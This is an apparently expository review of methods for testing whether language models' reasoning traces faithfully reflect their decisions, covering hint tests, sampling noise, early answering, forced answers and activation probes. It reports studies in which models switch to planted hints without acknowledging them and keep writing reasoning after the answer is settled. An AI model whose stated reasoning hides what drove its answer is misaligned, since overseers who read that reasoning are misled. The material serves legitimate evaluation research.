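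The reward also has a weakness that phi-CCT lacks. A model that never mentions the insertion earns the reward on every item without a flip, so the training data need enough flips for this strategy to score poorly. Cheah and colleagues checked whether unusually short explanations or copying from the prompt caused the improvement, and ruled out both.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared individual explanations directly. They altered what a model treats as fact to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions would answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it treats her as a researcher and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. A good test should give the first version a higher score for the explanation that she is a researcher than for the explanation that she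 is a lawyer.

Tests that altered the reasoning trace picked the faithful explanation more often when they measured changes in probability than when they recorded only whether the answer changed. Part of this advantage may arise because the study counts a tie between explanations as a failure, and scores with only two possible values often tie. All the tests in the study, including those that measured probabilities, often did no better than chance.

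## Telling a changed answer from random variation

A changed answer doesn't show that the tester's alteration caused the change, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

### Two runs on the same input

Suppose a model approves a loan application with probability 0.7 and refuses it otherwise. Two independent runs on that application disagree if one approves and the other refuses, which can happen in either order:

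$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

If an application gives one of two possible answers 70% of the time, a tester who runs it once before and once after an irrelevant change will see the answer change 42% of the time. In general, if $p$ is the probability of one of the two answers, the rate is $2p(1-p)$. It is about 2% when $p$ is 0.99 and peaks at 50% when $p$ is 0.5.

Taking the majority of five runs helps less than one might expect. The majority approves if at least three of the five runs do:

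$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

Two such majorities disagree with probability $2 \times 0.837 \times 0.163 \approx 27\%$. With 25 runs on each side, this falls to about 3%. If the model is evenly split on an item, more runs don't help, because the two majorities still disagree half the time.

Most items in a real test are more stable than the loan item. But if a fifth of the items vary as much as it does and the model always gives the same answer to the rest, single runs produce false flips on 8.4% of all items. Noise on this scale could hide the effect a tester is looking for. When researchers removed an object from a picture, as described earlier, only 11% of one model's answers flipped.

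The explanation varies along with the answer, so the tester should take both from the same run.

### What greedy decoding fixes and what it hides

Many testers use greedy decoding, usually by setting the temperature to 0. This removes the randomness of sampling but hides how close the decision was. A model that gives answer A a probability of 0.51 returns A every time, just like a model that gives it 0.99, although a trivial change of wording could change the first model's answer and not the second's.

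When a model reasons before it answers, greedy decoding may not return the answer the model gives most often under sampling. Suppose the first word of the reasoning is "Income" with probability 0.40, "Debts" with probability 0.35 and "Repayments" with probability 0.25, and the model approves the loan if the first word is "Income" and refuses it otherwise. Greedy decoding always picks "Income" and so always approves the loan, even though the model refuses it 60% of the time under sampling.

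Greedy decoding doesn't always give the same output twice. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a language model the differences are tiny, and they change which token is chosen only when the top two tokens have almost the same score.

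*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two replies were identical up to that word and then diverged.

One study ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size, which is the number of requests the system handles together. On the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9.15 points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero with the 32-bit format FP32. The standard deviation was under 2 points on the same questions for models that don't produce long reasoning, and the effect was also smaller on larger benchmarks. A long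 reasoning trace has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, and more text after each one for a different choice to affect.

Researchers disagree about why the order of the additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that the calculations repeat exactly when the server handles the same requests, and that the order changes because the batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. The experiment fits this account, since it varied batch size among other things. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes the variation to batching.

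Batching doesn't change the reply to every prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports one prompt that Qwen3-8B answered under greedy decoding in five batch settings. The reply changed at the 58th token when the batch contained eight copies of the prompt, but not with 32 or 128 copies, or with 128 mixed prompts. This example shows that batching can change a reply, but not how often it does. Still, a tester who sends the original questions when the server is quiet and the altered ones when it is busy has changed both the questions and the server load, which can affect batching.

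### Planting a hint in the prompt

Random variation matters especially in hint tests, which are a common way to test reasoning traces. The tester adds a suggested answer to the question, selects the items on which the model switches to that answer, and checks whether the model mentions the suggestion in its reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the method and found that models followed cues in the prompt, such as a user's opinion, without mentioning them in their reasoning.

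*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example question about the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". With the line "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" added, it answers "Hohokam", option B. A second model, GPT-4o, judges whether the first model says in its reasoning that the professor's opinion influenced the answer, and merely repeating the opinion doesn't count.

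The score is a fraction, and errors can enter both parts of it:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched items whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{switched items}}$$

Which items count as switched depends on how often the tester samples. Suppose a hint suggests B, and an item counts if the decision is A without the hint and B with it. For three invented items with two options, the chances of being counted are:

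| Probability of B without the hint | Probability of B with the hint | Counted with single runs | Counted with majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 21% | 14% |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 42% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 99.8% |

The hint has no effect on the model's answer to the first item, yet a test that uses single runs selects that item about one time in five. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the test marks the reasoning as unfaithful, even though the hint had no influence. On the second item, the hint doubles the probability of B, but single runs miss this effect more than half the time.

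The selection also depends on how the tester treats unreadable replies and whether the tester reads the answer from letter probabilities or from the text, since the two can disagree. Chua and Evans always read the answer after the reasoning.

### How hint studies deal with chance switching

Chua and Evans measured how often answers changed when they put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of each question, at temperature 0. The rates ranged from 1.1% to 4.2% across ten models and reflect sensitivity to wording as well as any remaining nondeterminism. They used these rates as a reason to study cues with higher switching rates, but did not subtract them from their results.

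Their published figures allow a rough correction. If $s$ is the switching rate with the hint, $c$ the rate of chance switching and $R$ the measured acknowledgement rate, then the rate among real switches is at most

$$\frac{R}{1 - c/s}$$

This assumes the worst case, in which every chance switch lands on the hinted answer and none of the reasoning in those cases credits the hint. For the professor hint, it gives:

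| Model | Switches after neutral phrase | Switches to the professor's answer | Acknowledgement, as measured | Acknowledgement, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 59% | 64% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 4.0% | 15.4% | 47% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.4% | 8.1% | 68% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | 15.3% | 7% | 9% |

Chance switching can't explain the main finding, that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledges the hint far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which is not one. In the worst case, it could account for nearly all of the 12-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. That case is unlikely because, with four options, chance switches would probably spread over the three other answers. If they spread evenly, the corrected figures would be about 61% and 51%.

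Random variation is a bigger problem when the hint is weak. When the user asked "Are you sure?", QwQ changed its answer 7.2% of the time and acknowledged the cue in 2.4% of those cases. It also changed its answer 4.0% of the time after the neutral phrase, so a large part of the changes after "Are you sure?" may have had nothing to do with that challenge. The comparison is loose because the neutral phrase came before a single question, while the challenge came in a later message.

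Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the method to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young relied on a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed to keep the answers stable, and counted every switch to the hinted answer as influence. The models ran on an online service, so Young could not control the batching.

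The six hints for each question all pointed to the same wrong answer and were compared with the same baseline run, so errors in the six comparisons are linked. If a model would usually choose the hinted answer without a hint but happened to choose another in its baseline run, all six hinted runs could look like switches. Depending on the model, baseline answers were unreadable for up to 58 of the 498 questions.

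Random switching probably didn't create the study's main pattern. When models switched to the hinted answer, they acknowledged a hint about stolen answers in their reasoning 79.4% of the time, but a hint that they had given that answer before only 35.5% of the time. These rates come from 3,232 and 650 switches, respectively. If 2% of all runs had switched to the hinted answer by chance, those runs would make up about 4% of the first group and 18% of the second. Removing them would raise the rates to at most 82% and 44%, so most of the gap would remain.

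*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) also keeps only the questions on which a hint changed the answer. Four large models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The paper then uses that ranking to check new measures of faithfulness that don't need hints. Errors in selecting the changed answers would affect that check, though they would have to be large to reverse a 35-point gap.

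### Sampling each version of the prompt thirty times

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, account for random variation much more carefully. They study odd behaviour in realistic settings, mostly real conversations between users and chatbots, where nobody has planted a cause. Their system, CHIVE, generates 30 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. The investigating model then edits the prompt to find the cause, with 30 new replies for each edit.

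Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program and gave the wrong output range for its function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made no difference. The names seem to have misled the model, since "max" suggests an upper limit but the function doesn't use it as one.

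A separate model answers the same yes/no question about every reply, such as whether the reply misstates the range, so the rates of "yes" answers before and after an edit are comparable. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changed this rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. They discard edits that fall between these thresholds. An agent then repeats each remaining edit from a description of it, and about 90% of the results replicate. Another check removes edits that changed more than one thing.

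The 50-point threshold excludes nearly all sampling noise. Even if a behaviour occurs in half of all replies, two sets of 30 replies will differ by 50 points or more in fewer than 0.02% of comparisons. The label "no effect" is less reliable, because a real shift of 20 points could easily be measured as 15 or less. The baseline may also be a little too high, because the investigator picked the behaviour from the same 30 replies used to measure the baseline. Rerunning the edit protects against this only if the baseline is measured again as well.

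The study uses these measured outcomes as the correct answers, not the investigator's explanations. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the outcomes. Training a model on such outcomes improved its predictions about its own behaviour, including in hint tests.

For the hint tests, Karvonen and colleagues used 10 replies with the hint and 10 without it, and applied the same two thresholds. With so few replies, an evenly split item would pass as a real effect about 2% of the time. They also required the model to give the hinted answer in at least 60% of the hinted replies. Qwen3.5-397B gave wrong answers that consistently so rarely that they had to let the hints point to correct answers too. Some items that count as switches after one run would probably fail the 60% requirement.

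### Judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint

Even if the switched items are selected perfectly, the share that acknowledge the hint remains uncertain. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to judge the same reasoning traces, taken from the 10,276 switches in the 12-model study. Under the first method, which searched for 38 text patterns, 74.4% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The figure rose to 82.6% when three language models also voted on the traces that matched no pattern, and it was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every trace.

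The last two methods differ by 12.9 points on average but disagree on 26.9% of the individual cases. The size of the gap depends on the hint:

| Hint | Patterns plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert favours the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question reveals the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
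| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the expert hint, 883 traces passed under the combined method and failed under Claude, while only 2 did the reverse. Young explains that the patterns detect a mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on it. A trace that notes the professor's view but argues for the same option on other grounds would therefore pass under the patterns and fail under Claude.

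The choice of method can reverse the order of two models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The study compared the automatic methods only with each other, not with human labels, so we can't tell which was more accurate. For a faithfulness test, it seems better to check whether the explanation says the answer depended on the hint, since a model can mention a hint without revealing that it followed it.

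If an answer switched by chance, the reasoning may mention the professor's opinion and rightly give it no weight. A search for mentions counts that trace as faithful, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint counts it as unfaithful. Neither result means much, because the hint didn't cause the switch.

### Alternatives to a single reply

A tester who doesn't want to rely on one reply can use several to define the decision, or can use extra runs to measure the noise:

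| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | Several runs of both versions, often five or more | One answer is clearly ahead of the others |
| Full distribution of answers | Ten to thirty runs of both versions, or more for small effects | The runs are independent, and the tester reads both versions equally well |
| Repeated runs of the unaltered input | As little as one extra run per item | The alteration doesn't itself make the answers more or less stable |

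Using the most frequent answer across repeated runs gives one label per item, so it works for tests that count changed answers. It doesn't capture shifts in how often each answer appears unless the most frequent answer changes. Each run also produces its own explanation, and only those from runs that gave the most frequent answer explain the recorded decision.

Comparing full distributions keeps that information, but random variation makes differences look larger than they are. If a model approves a loan 70% of the time, two sets of 10 replies will differ by about 16 percentage points on average even when nothing has been altered, and two sets of 30 will differ by about 9. A measured shift therefore needs a threshold or an error bar. When the model answers without reasoning and the interface shows the probabilities, the tester can read the distribution from a single run.

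Repeating only the unaltered input takes far fewer runs than repeating every version. In Young's design, a second baseline run for every question would add 5,976 runs to the 41,832, or about 14%, while ten runs of every version would bring the total to 418,320. With greedy decoding, an exact repeat may reveal almost no variation, so a harmless change of wording, like the one Chua and Evans used, is a better baseline. Testers can use either baseline to correct an average, but not to identify which particular switches happened by chance.

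Testers who need to judge individual explanations can run each item once with the hint and once without it, then resample only the items whose two answers differ. In the 12-model study, ten new runs with the hint and ten without it for each of those items would keep the total number of runs to about half of 418,320. The new runs have to replace the original pair, because the tester selected that pair for disagreeing. This method still misses items on which the hint had a real effect but the first two runs happened to agree.

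## Forcing an answer out of unfinished reasoning

Repeated runs show how often a model reaches each answer, but not where in a reasoning trace the answer settles. That point matters because text the model writes after it can't have produced the answer. To find the point, a tester has to read a decision from an unfinished trace, which may not contain one yet.

### Early answering

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called early answering. The tester cuts off the reasoning trace at successive points, adds a prompt for an answer, and compares each forced answer with the one given after the full trace.

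Lanham and colleagues illustrate this with the question of what 5! equals. In the full trace, the model writes out 1×2×3×4×5, calculates 120, and states the answer. The tester keeps only the opening sentence, which lists the factors, and asks "Final answer?" If the model replies 120, it didn't need to write out the rest.

In the main experiments, a model with 175 billion parameters answered questions from eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 reasoning traces per question. The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn. They then asked for the single most likely answer, wrote the start of the reply up to an opening parenthesis, and compared the probabilities of the option letters. They used the same procedure to read the answer after the full trace, which they compared with the answers from the shortened traces.

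Their summary measure is the area over the curve. The curve shows how often a shortened trace gives the same answer as the full one, plotted against how much of the trace remains. The area above it is 0 if every shortened trace gives the final answer, and it grows the later the answer settles. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
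|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA: algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA: logic questions | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy: school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other science tasks. The area is a poor measure of how much reasoning helps. LogiQA has the second-highest area, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point, so it must have made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones.

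### What a settled answer implies about the remaining text

If further steps no longer change the answer, Lanham and colleagues infer that the remaining reasoning is post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was inevitable. They acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning that affects the answer can still be misleading. But they argue that there are fewer ways for reasoning to be unfaithful if it isn't post hoc.

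On easy questions, a model's answer is almost guaranteed to settle early. If a model answers 96% of ARC Easy questions correctly both with and without reasoning, the two sets of answers must agree on at least 92%, even if the model reached them in different ways.

Text that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been able to change it, as a check can when it finds an error. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) examined 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B for paragraphs that open with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". The forced answer was already right before 42.6% of these paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged. Yet when Vitenko altered the model's internal activity to discourage such checks, accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points. The alteration may have done other damage, but the drop is a reason not to call every check that confirms an answer decorative.

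### How often answers change along the trace

The traces that Lanham and colleagues studied averaged four sentences, while newer reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied early answering to these longer traces. After each sentence, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, then the opening of an answer in the expected format, such as a JSON field or a LaTeX box. This produces a sequence of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ comes before any reasoning and $A_n$ after all of it.

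Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine four very different tasks:

| Task | Answer changed at least once | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33.0% | 867 |
| Numeric answers | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 |
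| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 |

The figures in the table include a change of answer only if the new answer lasted for several sentences in a row. When brief changes are included too, the answer changed in 41.4% of multiple-choice traces and 80.6% of numeric ones.

The model settled early when it only had to choose a tool, but on numeric problems its answer usually changed during the reasoning. Tool choice accounted for 1,000 of the 3,500 traces, which lowers the overall rate of changed answers. The tool row also gives a poor estimate of how much the model writes after deciding, because its token count seems to cover only the about 12 traces in which the answer changed.

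An answer can be stable and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the answer never changed in 48.9% of the traces, but accuracy was 5.2%.

### Letting the model continue instead

When a forced answer differs from the final one, the model may have needed the missing text, or being forced to answer may have disrupted its reasoning. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes by reading the same partial trace in two ways.

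For a forced answer, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of a LaTeX box, then let the model write up to 64 tokens under greedy decoding. For a free continuation, they added nothing and let the model carry on to its own final answer. They sampled eight continuations from each partial trace $c$ and computed the share that reached the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PSC}(c) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

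PSC stands for prefix self-consistency. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, a problem counted as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 70% were recoverable from the first 10% of the trace, but the forced answer was correct for only 34%.

Wang and Zhu also report 75%, 80%, 82% and 89% for free continuation at the same checkpoint. The figures differ partly because they use different measures and sets of problems. For example, the 80% covers 100 problems, and the 89% covers only problems the model could solve. The 70% is the share of all problems that met the six-out-of-eight threshold.

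They counted 208 wrong forced answers among the 350 recoverable problems, a failure rate of about 59%. Their abstract understates this rate as 42%, which is the share of all 500 problems.

### Five ways to demand an answer

Wang and Zhu repeated the test with five forcing phrases on 100 problems. They give the full wording of only the original phrase and describe the others with short labels. This table shows how often the forced answer was correct at 10% of the trace:

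| Forcing phrase | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Therefore, the final answer is", then a box | 35% | 27% | 26% |
| Natural: similar to the boxed form | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| Soft: "answer is" | 35% | 29% | 18% |
| Direct: "Final answer:" | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Plain: a bare number | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| Free continuation, for comparison | 80% | 78% | 94% |

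Since every phrase did much worse than free continuation, Wang and Zhu conclude that the gap doesn't come from the format. But the phrase clearly matters, because Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy on the same partial traces ranged from 5% to 41%. A tester who used only the plain phrase would have missed most of the correct answers they could have gotten with another phrase.

They also relate the gap to the total variation distance, the measure of probability shifts used in the Correlational Counterfactual Test. For a forcing phrase $s$, the bound is:

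$$P_{\text{free}}(a^* \mid c) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^* \mid c, s) \;\le\; d_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}})$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. The correct answer is one such set, so the distance is at least the difference in the probability of the correct answer. If free continuation gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 and forcing gives it with probability 0.3, the distance is at least 0.6.

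The bound therefore measures how much the two readings differ, not why. It would hold whether the phrase had disrupted the model or the model hadn't finished calculating. It also applies to average probabilities, not to the 36-point difference between 70% and 34%, because the 70% is the share of problems above a threshold.

Greedy decoding can also make the gap look larger. Suppose a model forced to answer assigns a probability of 0.45 to the correct answer and 0.55 to a wrong one. Greedy decoding always returns the wrong answer and scores 0. If half of the free continuations are correct, the gap is 50 points. Sampling the forced answers would reduce it to 5.

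### Does the model already know the answer?

The subtitle of Wang and Zhu's paper says that models know the answer before they can say it. In one of their examples, the function is $f(x) = 2^x$ and the problem asks for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$. The values along the way are:

$$f(1) = 2, \quad f(2) = 4, \quad f(4) = 16, \quad f(16) = 65{,}536, \quad \sqrt{65{,}536} = 256$$

At 10% of the trace, the forced answer was 4, while all eight free continuations reached 256. Wang and Zhu describe 4 as $f(1)$, the result of the first step, but it is the second intermediate value. Either way, the example doesn't show that the model had already computed 256 at that point, because it could have calculated the remaining values during each continuation.

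Their own measurements support this reading. On 100 MATH-500 problems, continuations from 10% of the trace averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original traces, so the model had as much room to work out the answer as it had the first time.

Starting from scratch worked almost as well as starting from the partial trace. On problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, a majority vote over eight complete attempts from scratch was 87.6% accurate, while continuations from the first 10% of the trace averaged 89.0%. The different scoring methods make this comparison rough. By this measure, a model that reliably solves a type of problem counts as having the answer before it has written anything.

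Wang and Zhu say that recoverability describes the model's behaviour, not its internal state. A high score shows that the model can still reach the correct answer from a given point. It doesn't show that the decision was already made, or that the text after that point was unnecessary.

However, unfinished work does not explain every wrong forced answer. Another problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. The forced answer was 50 until 80% of the way through the trace. Together with the effect of the phrases, this suggests that forcing sometimes disrupts an answer that is nearly complete.

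Free continuation is also limited for faithfulness tests because PSC compares the answers with an answer key, so a model that was always going to give the same wrong answer would score 0. It would be better to count how many continuations reach the answer the model finally gave.

### Studies in which forcing worked better

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict world events. To force an answer, they left the model's reasoning section empty and opened the answer field. They then compared the forced answers with ordinary replies that included reasoning. They call forced answering a near-exact proxy for the model's answer and confidence.

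The evidence is good for confidence, since the levels the model stated with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. Accuracy was also only 1.9 points higher with reasoning.

The answers themselves match less well. The forced answer matched the most frequent ordinary answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of less familiar questions. It is therefore not a near-exact proxy, although part of the mismatch may be random variation.

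Sarfati and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.982, but it is between forced answers sampled from the model and the probabilities of forced answers. It shows that reading the distribution of forced answers takes little compute, but not that this distribution matches the answers the model gives after reasoning.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, conclude that the phrase used to force an answer matters little. They cut the traces of small DeepSeek models on MATH-500 every 512 tokens, closed the reasoning and asked for a boxed answer. As a check, they also closed the reasoning on 160 shortened traces without adding a phrase. The model gave no answer in 69% of these cases. In the other 50 or so, the answers with and without the phrase were both correct or both wrong 85.7% of the time.

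This check compares one phrase with no phrase, so it doesn't contradict the large differences that Wang and Zhu found between phrases. It also leaves out cases where the model wouldn't have answered yet, which may be where forcing matters most.

Their stronger evidence comes from 379 points in the reasoning where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a correct forced answer. They sampled four free continuations from each point. All four kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average. A correct forced answer is therefore good evidence of the trace's final answer, at least for this model and these problems.

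A forced answer can differ from the model's final answer when someone inserts misleading text into the reasoning. At 90 points in unfinished reasoning, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that claimed the earlier work contained an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct 32.2% of the time and repeated the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. When the model continued freely, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time.

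This is direct evidence that a test of causal faithfulness can give opposite results depending on which output counts as the decision. If the tester forces an answer right after inserting a sentence with an error, the decision seems to depend heavily on the written reasoning. If the tester lets the model continue, the decision seems to depend very little on that sentence. Both results are accurate, because the model can notice and correct the error when it continues.

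Zhou and colleagues also point out that plots of forced accuracy against the number of tokens can mislead, because easy problems finish early and the traces still running at high token counts come from harder ones. For the 1.5B model, forced accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But when the researchers followed the same traces over each interval, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points, so the fall came from the change in which traces were left.

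### Why the studies disagree

The apparent contradictions shrink when the studies are set side by side:

| Study | Required answer | Point at which the tester forces it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, multiple choice | One letter | From the start, after every sentence | Forced answer after the full trace | 67% never change |
| Datta and colleagues, numeric | One short number | From the start, after every sentence | Forced answer after the full trace | 23.5% never change |
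| Wang and Zhu | Solution to a maths problem | After 10% of the trace | Correct answer | 34% are correct |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Short forecast | Before any reasoning | Most frequent answer after reasoning | 67% match |

The amount of calculation required probably explains much of the difference. A forecast depends largely on evidence in the prompt and facts the model already has, so the model can make one immediately. To evaluate a nested function, the model has to work out intermediate results, and a forced reply gives it little chance to do so. Multiple choice also makes agreement easier, because a random guess among four letters matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

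The way the tester interrupts the model may matter too. Datta et al., Sarfati et al. and Zhou et al. all close the reasoning section before asking for an answer. Wang and Zhu's published formula adds the forcing phrase directly to the partial trace, with no marker to end the reasoning. The model might then continue its working and fill the box with an intermediate result. Nobody has tested the two versions on the same traces, so this remains a possible cause.

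The gap also narrows as the trace goes on. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it fell from 54 points at 10% of the trace to about 5 points at 70%, measured by average probabilities. Late in a trace, a request for the final answer is a natural next step, as it is after completed reasoning.

A tester can take a sample of unfinished traces, let the model continue each one freely, and also force an answer from each with several different phrases. If the answers for each trace agree, it hardly matters which method the tester uses. If the forced answers vary with the phrase, the tester can't treat any one of them as the model's decision at that point.

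### Reading the answer from internal activity

Forced answers and free continuations both require the model to write more text. A probe avoids this because it is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Training the probe does not change the model.

*Reasoning Theater* used probes to predict which option the model would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct. The researchers trained them on partial traces of many lengths. These probes combine information from all tokens so far:

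$$z = W\sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot h_u)}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$, and training sets the values of $q$, $W$ and $b$. The weight $\alpha_t$ determines how much token $t$ contributes, and $z$ contains one score per option. On MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the best probe's accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace, was 88.0%. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time reached 31.9%, not much better than chance.

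The researchers compared the probe with a forced answer and with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the partial trace and either predicted the final answer or replied "N/A".

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the reader did so only much later. In one case, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times. The probe had given the final answer a probability above 90% from the first step.

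On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three readings started much lower and improved as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate, which suggests the written reasoning helped the model reach its answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reader still improved noticeably faster than the other two.

The researchers call text performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its answer can already be decoded. But some of the early gap between the probe and the reader on MMLU may come from the researchers' instructions. They told the reader not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the trace clearly favoured an option, restrictions the probe did not have. The reader was therefore bound to do badly while the trace was still introducing the question.

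Probes and forced answers can also disagree. In two DeepSeek models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of MMLU traces, even though the probes for all the models approached perfect accuracy by the end. The researchers suspect that forcing makes a model produce a plausible answer from its reasoning so far, much as in the nested-function example.

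### What a decodable answer shows

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the final answer, but not that the model has made a decision or uses this information to make one. An experienced court reporter might similarly predict most verdicts from the charges alone, before the jury has decided.

In *Reasoning Theater*, probes on DeepSeek-R1 did better than chance while the model was still reading the question. The model can hardly have settled on an answer before reading the whole question, so at that stage the probes must have been detecting something weaker, such as a first inclination.

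A probe might also compute part of the answer itself. To check this, the researchers trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, about chance. This control is weak because even a powerful probe would score about chance, since random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions. A better reason to doubt that the probe computes the answer is that it is only a weighted average followed by a simple linear classifier, which has little ability to solve exam questions on its own.

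Altering the input gives stronger evidence. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. In 460 cases, removing one article changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of those 107, the output of a probe trained on the model's activations to predict whether the forecast was correct still moved in the same direction as the forecast. The activations therefore reflected influences that the written reasoning didn't show. To prove that the model used what the probe detected, a researcher would have to change those activations and see whether the answer changed.

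A tester who treats a probe's output as the model's decision must also allow for the probe's errors, which can create false label flips just as a parser's can. It is safer to record the model's own final answer as the decision and use the probe to study how early it can predict that answer.

### Answers without any reasoning

All these readings need a baseline from before the reasoning starts. If a forced answer at 10% of the trace matches the final answer in 70% of cases, but an answer with no reasoning matches just as often, then the test has detected no effect from the first tenth of the trace.

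Datta and colleagues' $A_0$ is such a baseline. Removing all reasoning from Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on multiple-choice questions and by 60.3 points on numeric ones. Most of the reasoning on the numeric problems can't have merely explained an answer the model already had, even though the model wrote a lot of text after its answer last changed.

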